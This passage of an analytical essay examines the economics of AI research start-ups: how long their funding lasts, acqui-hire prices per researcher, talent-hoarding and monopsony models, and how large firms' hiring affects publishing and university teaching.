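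The table also assumes that spending stays constant, which is its least realistic assumption. Suppose Discovery Loop spent a year at the lowest level and then multiplied its compute by ten, as SSI expects to do. It would have $977 million left after the first year and would then spend $1.45 billion a year, so its money would last about twenty months in total. If raising the next round took six months, the company would have fourteen months to produce something that impressed investors. Sutskever's reported $5 billion from Nvidia would last a little over two and a half years at Reflection's rate of spending.

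A billion dollars can remove the pressure to sell for about five years if the founders keep their experiments small, and for well under two if they scale up. Most of them intend to scale up, and they raised the money partly from companies that profit when they do. Reflection's contract runs to the end of 2029, but after the first three months either side can end it with ninety days' notice. Reflection can therefore stop paying if money gets short, but the supplier, a competitor, can take away most of its computers on the same notice.

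Even a lab that spends slowly will eventually have to let its investors cash out. Venture funds usually have to return money to their own backers after about ten years, so they will want the company sold or listed on a stock market well before then. A company normally needs revenue to list, and of the four in the table only Thinking Machines Lab has a product on sale.

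## How the prospect of a sale changes what people do

Founders, researchers, investors and large firms all know that a research company without revenue will probably need a buyer, and this can affect their decisions years before anyone makes an offer. These effects are hard to document because few people say publicly that they are planning for a sale. Economists have modelled some of them, and the deals since 2012 provide scattered evidence on the others.

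### Founders

A founder who plans to sell the team rather than products doesn't have to find customers, only to show outsiders how good the team is. A paper or a high score on a public test can do that well before any sales come in. Buyers have rewarded this approach. Salesforce recorded almost no value for MetaMind's image service, and ServiceNow wound down Element AI's business with its customers, so winning those customers probably added little to either price.

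Google valued DeepMind in much the same way. Business Insider reported at the time of the sale that the company had made several e-commerce applications and games, but Google based its opening offer on a fixed sum for each scientist and did not count these products. The same article, citing the company-data firm DueDil, put DeepMind's bank balance at $23 million, less than half of what it had reportedly raised. If a dozen of its fifty staff had cost $1 million each a year and the rest $200,000, the money would have lasted little more than a year. A lab that puts off earning revenue soon needs another investor or a buyer.

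The claim that founders neglect revenue because they expect a sale is only an inference. Hassabis had told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, and most scientists who start a research company would publish whether or not anyone might buy it. DNNresearch is the one clear case, since Hinton has said he set it up to be bought. The inference at least fits a wider trend. Benkert and colleagues cite work by Ederer and Pellegrino, who found that American start-ups increasingly sell themselves instead of listing on a stock market.

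Founders who are not yet famous probably face the most pressure to produce visible results. MetaMind's launch announcement in 2014 was full of test scores. Ilya Sutskever's company SSI has raised billions while keeping its research secret, because investors already know what he can do.

### Researchers

Hinton stated the researchers' motive most plainly when he said that acquisition money was ten times bigger than salary money. According to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025), he bought an island in Ontario's Georgian Bay in 2013, after the sale. He had been a professor for three decades.

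Some academics worried early on that an interest in getting rich would spread through their field. In December 2013 Alex Rubinsteyn, a bioinformatics researcher, complained that Mark Zuckerberg's visit to the NIPS conference had crossed a boundary between universities and Silicon Valley. He told MIT Technology Review that academics earn status by what they know, whereas people in Silicon Valley earn it by running a company or being rich, "and then people around those people also think about getting rich".

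Most academics who left seem to have been drawn by a job rather than the chance to sell a company. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, the economists Gofman and Jin (2022) counted 211 full or partial departures of AI professors from universities between 2004 and 2018. In 149 cases the professor took a job in industry, and in the other 62 (29%) the professor started an AI company. A job could also pay very well without the risk of starting a company. Gofman and Jin cite pay of more than $1.9 million for Sutskever at OpenAI in 2016, when it was still a nonprofit.

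The prospect of a sale is worth much less to a start-up's employees than to its founders. Recent hires at Windsurf got nothing from Google's deal until another company bought what remained. A cautious recruit would now want a contract that treats a licence-and-hire deal as a sale. Start-ups don't publish their employment terms, so it is unknown whether many recruits have asked for one.

### Investors

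Radical Ventures, a venture firm that backs AI companies, writes that a growing number of investors see elite AI researchers as "an asset class in their own right". It says this view helps justify huge funding rounds, partly because investors think the researchers' value protects them from losses. Presumably they expect that a large firm may pay for the team even if its research leads nowhere.

A little arithmetic shows how much such protection could matter. Suppose that a successful research company returns five times the investors' money and a failed one returns a fraction R of it. If q is the chance of success, the investors break even when

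5q + R(1 − q) = 1, or q = (1 − R) / (5 − R)

If a success would return five times their money, investors need a 20% chance of success to break even on average when a failure returns nothing. They need 11% if they expect to recover half their money after a failure, and only 2.4% if they expect to recover nine-tenths, ignoring what the money could have earned elsewhere. An investor who is confident of finding a buyer can therefore fund research that would otherwise seem too unlikely to succeed.

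Recent deals have come close to the last case. Adept's investors got their money back, Inflection's made a small profit, and Google's payment to Contextual AI roughly equalled the $80 million it had raised in 2024, according to Benzinga's *Google DeepMind Pays Up to $90 Million to Hire Contextual AI Talent*. All three companies had fallen well short of their original plans. But the protection looks better in a list of deals than it is, because the list leaves out companies that closed without finding a buyer. The protection also depends on demand for people from a handful of large firms, which might all stop hiring this way at once in a recession.

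Investors have behaved as if they were willing to pay for teams alone. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than forty new research companies that together raised $40 billion in three years, often with first rounds of a billion dollars. Sacra's *Investors Underwrite Frontier AI Teams*, a market-research note on Thinking Machines Lab, describes the same pattern. Neither can show how much of this money was invested in the expectation of a sale and how much in the hope of an enormous success. One way to find out is to ask what a buyer would pay for the people.

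### Prices per head

| Deal | Reported price | People counted | Price per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology acqui-hires, 2009–2013 | Mostly $2.5m to $7.5m | About 6 on average | Roughly $0.4m to $1.3m |
| DNNresearch, 2012 | $44m | 3 | $14.7m |
| DeepMind, 2014 | $650m | About 75 | $8.7m |
| Contextual AI, 2026 | $80m to $100m | More than 20 | Under $4m to $5m |
| Poolside, 2026 | $6bn | 109 | $55m |

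The figures for ordinary acqui-hires come from Chatterji and Patro's study of 98 deals, which Bar-Isaac and colleagues summarise. Buyers have evidently paid far more for AI researchers than for typical start-up engineers, but comparing the AI deals with one another is much harder.

The price per head is hard to calculate because staff counts are uncertain. DueDil put DeepMind's staff at between 50 and 75, while Hassabis later recalled around 100, according to Business Insider. The price per head for 100 people is half that for 50. The count for Poolside is the number of people Nvidia offered jobs, some of whom may have refused.

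Google bought all of DeepMind's shares, and with them its code and patents, whereas Nvidia's $6 billion bought a licence. That money will go to Poolside's investors, so whatever Nvidia pays the 109 recruits comes on top. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's separate $1 billion investment valued the remaining company at $12 billion before the new money. That is a very high value for a company about to lose nearly all its engineers. Either Nvidia thinks the technology and the founders, who stayed, are worth a great deal without the staff, or it had little reason to bargain over the valuation.

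The price per head also depends on bargaining power and the date. DNNresearch had four bidders, while Contextual had only one reported bidder. Prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2012, so DNNresearch would cost over $20 million a head in today's money. An average also hides differences between people. Counting only Bengio's dozen deep-learning experts would bring DeepMind's price per head almost up to Poolside's.

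Prices per person in other deals give a rough idea of how well a sale would protect investors. Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's company, has raised $1.2 billion and has 43 people. At $5 million each, about what Google paid at Contextual, a buyer would pay $215 million for them, or 18 cents for each dollar invested. At DNNresearch's price it would be 53 cents, and at Poolside's nearly two dollars. Even at Poolside's price, the 33 people who list SSI as their employer would bring in $1.8 billion, less than a quarter of the roughly $8 billion it has reportedly raised. Unspent cash would add to what investors got back in both cases, and a buyer might pay extra for a founder like Dean or Sutskever. But investors in companies of this size are probably betting mostly on success.

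### Buyers who pay to keep a team from a rival

Talent hoarding means hiring or buying a team partly to keep it from a rival, even where the rival would make better use of it. In *Startup Acquisitions*, Benkert and colleagues work out when a firm that cares only about profit would do this. In their model, two equal firms compete in one market and a start-up sells something unrelated, so neither firm would buy the start-up to remove a competitor. A firm may suit the team well or badly, and it learns which only by getting to know the team. One firm finds the start-up first and can make an offer. If the start-up refuses, the other firm can make one. The start-up accepts any price at least equal to what it could earn alone.

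In an invented example, a start-up can earn 12 by itself. Firm A finds it first but suits the team badly, and would earn only 10 more by owning it. If firm B suits the team well, B would earn 14 more by owning it, and A would lose 6 in profits because B had become a stronger competitor. If A knows that B is a good fit, it will pay up to 16, the 10 it would gain plus the 6 it would avoid losing. A buys the start-up for 12, although the team would earn more by itself or at B.

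A usually has to guess whether B is a good fit. If the chance is λ, the most A will pay is 10 + 6λ. The start-up costs 12, so A buys whenever λ is at least one-third. In general, a badly suited firm buys the team when

λ ≥ (V − a) / d

where V is what the start-up could earn alone, a is what the team adds to the badly suited firm's profits, and d is what that firm would lose if a well-suited rival got the team. Hoarding is therefore more likely when start-ups are cheap, when a good fit is common and when a stronger rival would do a lot of damage.

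The outcome depends heavily on A bidding first. If both firms bid at once, B also counts what it would lose if A got the team. If that loss is 3, B will pay up to 17, more than A's 16. A would win only if B's loss were below 2. Benkert and colleagues think that one firm usually finds a start-up before its rivals do. They point to an official study of purchases by five American technology giants in the 2010s, in which about 65% of the deals cost less than $25 million and more than half of the companies had fewer than ten employees.

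The best-known research start-ups, by contrast, had more than one potential buyer. Four companies bid for DNNresearch, and Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted DeepMind. A start-up that publishes papers becomes known to every large firm at once, so hoarding is less likely in the famous cases than in small deals that nobody reports. Hoarding also costs more when the start-up bargains well. If the start-up in the example could make a well-suited B pay the full 14, it would hold out for more from A, and A would buy only if the chance that B was a good fit were at least one-half.

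Hoarding also becomes less common when many firms compete, because one stronger rival then does each of them little harm. The decline isn't steady, however, and in one of the paper's examples hoarding is more common with three firms than with two. A dominant firm hoards more readily because it has the most to lose.

A firm that bought a patent its rival could use better would gain by licensing it to the rival. But a firm cannot sell its employees, so a team that would be more useful to a rival stays where it is until its members leave. Being able to resell a start-up's technology even makes it cheaper to hoard its people, because the buyer recovers part of the price.

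A firm can also keep a team from a rival by buying a minority stake large enough to block a sale, and the team goes on working where it is. Benkert and colleagues find that such investments happen more often than full purchases would but waste less. Google and Nvidia own stakes in several of the new research companies. It is not public whether these stakes include any right to block a sale, and Google's stake in Anthropic came without voting rights.

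The direct evidence of how much talent firms have hoarded is mainly opinion. After the technology firms' mass layoffs of 2022 and 2023, the commentator John Gruber wrote that the biggest companies had tried to hire everyone "to keep talent away from competitors". Sam Lessin, whose file-sharing start-up Drop.io Facebook bought in 2010 and promptly closed, said much the same. The layoffs fit the model, in which a firm that keeps a team only to deny it to a rival can let the team go once a recession makes the rival unlikely to want it. But higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom would have caused layoffs anyway.

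Nvidia may have had a different motive at Poolside. The journalist 杨, in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*, connects the deal with Nvidia's support for open models. Nvidia wants many companies to use AI, since that sustains demand for its chips, and it does not want a few large firms to control the technology. With this aim, it would want the team to be productive.

### Buying out the other employer

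Bar-Isaac and colleagues study how a purchase affects the team's pay. Suppose an engineer produces 12 for a start-up and would produce 15 for a large firm. The lowest wage she will accept is 3, and her enjoyment of working at the start-up is worth another 2 to her. If the large firm tries to hire her directly, the start-up will raise her wage as far as 12 to keep her. The large firm must then offer 14 to make up for the lost enjoyment, leaving it a profit of 1.

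If the large firm buys the start-up instead of making her a direct offer, it has to pay the owners only the 9 that they earn by employing her at a wage of 3. Nobody else is then bidding for her, so the firm can keep her wage at 3, although her old job was worth 5 to her and a direct offer would have given her 14. The firm spends 12 in all and makes a profit of 3. This explains why a buyer would pay shareholders when it could have hired their employee directly.

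The purchase can also put her in the wrong job. If she would produce only 13 for the large firm, hiring her directly would lose money, but buying the start-up for a total of 12 would still be profitable. She would then produce 13 in a job she likes less, instead of 12 in a job worth an extra 2 to her, which makes a total of 14.

A threat to poach makes this worse. Suppose now that she gets no special enjoyment from the start-up and would produce only 10 for the large firm. If the owners refuse to sell, the large firm bids for her directly, and they have to raise her wage to 10 to keep her. Their profit falls from 9 to 2. They gain by selling at any price above 2, and the large firm can afford up to 7. They sell, and her output falls from 12 to 10 when she moves.

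Real buyers have made similar moves. Facebook approached one of DeepMind's researchers around the time it was trying to buy the company, and Meta approached more than a dozen of Mira Murati's staff after she refused to sell Thinking Machines Lab. The rest of the model fits the less famous members of a bought team better than the team's stars, whose pay buyers usually raise.

Cestone's comments on the paper, *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power Discussion*, connect acqui-hires with non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival. She also notes that a firm might hold on to skilled people to stop competitors from entering or growing. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so buying a company may be one of the few ways to get a similar effect there. That would help explain why buyers there pay for companies whose staff they could hire away, though Coyle and Polsky's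 interviews pointed to a different reason, good relations with investors.

### The case for an easy sale

The prospect of a sale distorts the choices of founders and buyers, but it also brings money into research that few people would otherwise fund. Gofman and Jin cite an earlier paper by Jin, who found that the prospect of funding or a takeover by a technology giant encourages people to start companies. They contrast this with the work of Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, who argue that large platforms create a "kill zone" around their business, where newcomers struggle to get started. The two findings may apply to different start-ups. A company that competes with Google's products has reason to fear Google, while one with an interesting research team and no product seems a more likely purchase.

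Large firms also make some teams more productive. In December 2013 Peter Norvig of Google told MIT Technology Review that the company attracted academics with its computers and the number of people it could let them hire, and that it had a copy of the Web "sitting around". DeepMind could not have bought these resources for itself. In the terms of Benkert and colleagues' model, a large firm is more likely to suit the team well because of its compute.

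More compute doesn't always improve the outcome, because a firm that expects its rival to be a good fit has more reason to hoard. The table gives the team's average value in the invented example when each firm has the same chance of suiting it well. If nobody could buy the team, it would always be worth 12.

| Chance that a firm suits the team well | Does a badly suited firm A buy it? | Average value of the team |
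|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 12.7 |
| 40% | Yes | 11.6 |
| 60% | Yes | 12.4 |
| 80% | Yes | 13.2 |

When good fits are rare, badly suited firms don't hoard, and the only sales are useful ones. When good fits are common, firms hoard, but the team usually joins a firm that suits it anyway. Sales do harm on average only between these extremes, which in this example means when the chance of a good fit is between one-third and one-half. Benkert and colleagues reach a similar result for consumers, who also lose the start-up's own product. A competition authority would have to know how well each buyer suits each team to block the right deals, and the economists conclude that the case for stricter review remains open.

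Some of the money that the prospect of a sale attracts is also badly spent. That prospect protects investors who fund a bad idea as much as those who fund a brave one, as long as the people behind the idea are famous enough that a buyer would want to hire them.

### Effects on science

The prospect of a sale probably increases publishing before the sale and reduces it afterwards. A start-up that wants buyers to notice its team has a reason to publish, and to work on problems with public scores that outsiders can compare. Slower work that no test measures, such as theory or studies of how existing systems fail, is less likely to attract buyers. After the sale, the buyer has little need to publicize the team this way, and researchers who leave universities for large firms publish far fewer papers. Nobody knows which effect is larger, because nobody can observe what a start-up would have published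 with no hope of a sale.

Limits on publishing can also hold down pay, because rival employers bid less for researchers whose recent work is secret and hard to judge. Buying out those rivals would have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's stricter publishing rules may therefore help it to keep people at lower cost, although many have left anyway. There is no evidence that Google intended the rules to hold down pay.

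The effect on teaching is better documented. Gofman and Jin studied 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI start-ups. They counted how many tenured AI professors each university had lost four to six years before a group of students graduated. Where the loss was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between universities, nearly 5% fewer of the graduates founded AI companies. The companies they founded raised 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less on average.

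The effect seems to come from lost knowledge. It was strongest for students with master's degrees or doctorates, when the departing professors specialized in deep learning, and in the ten highest-ranked computer science departments. Departures of untenured staff made no significant difference, and neither did departures in the three years before graduation, when most of the students had already had a chance to learn from the professor.

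Other explanations fit less well. The best doctoral students did not go elsewhere, judging by where the winners of prestigious fellowships enrolled. The universities were not in general decline, since their graduates founded as many software companies outside AI as before. Local economies don't explain it either, because 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city. If the professors had hired the best students themselves, the students they had taught should have been the most affected, but the opposite was true.

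The study measures only founders and their funding, so it cannot show how much the students' research suffered. It also covers graduates only up to 2018, and later students have had far more free courses and open models to learn from. Still, it suggests that the large firms' hiring reduces the supply of start-ups they might later want to buy.

Some arrangements soften the loss to universities. Google supported Hinton's remaining students in Toronto, and it gave Oxford a substantial contribution when it bought two start-ups there (Tobe, 2014, *Google adding to UK DeepMind Acquisition*). Companies were running out of people to recruit, and Bengio told MIT Technology Review that he had started to receive industry grants for that reason. He had stayed at his university because he didn't think earning ten times more would make him happier, and that year he planned to go from training four graduate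 students to fifteen.
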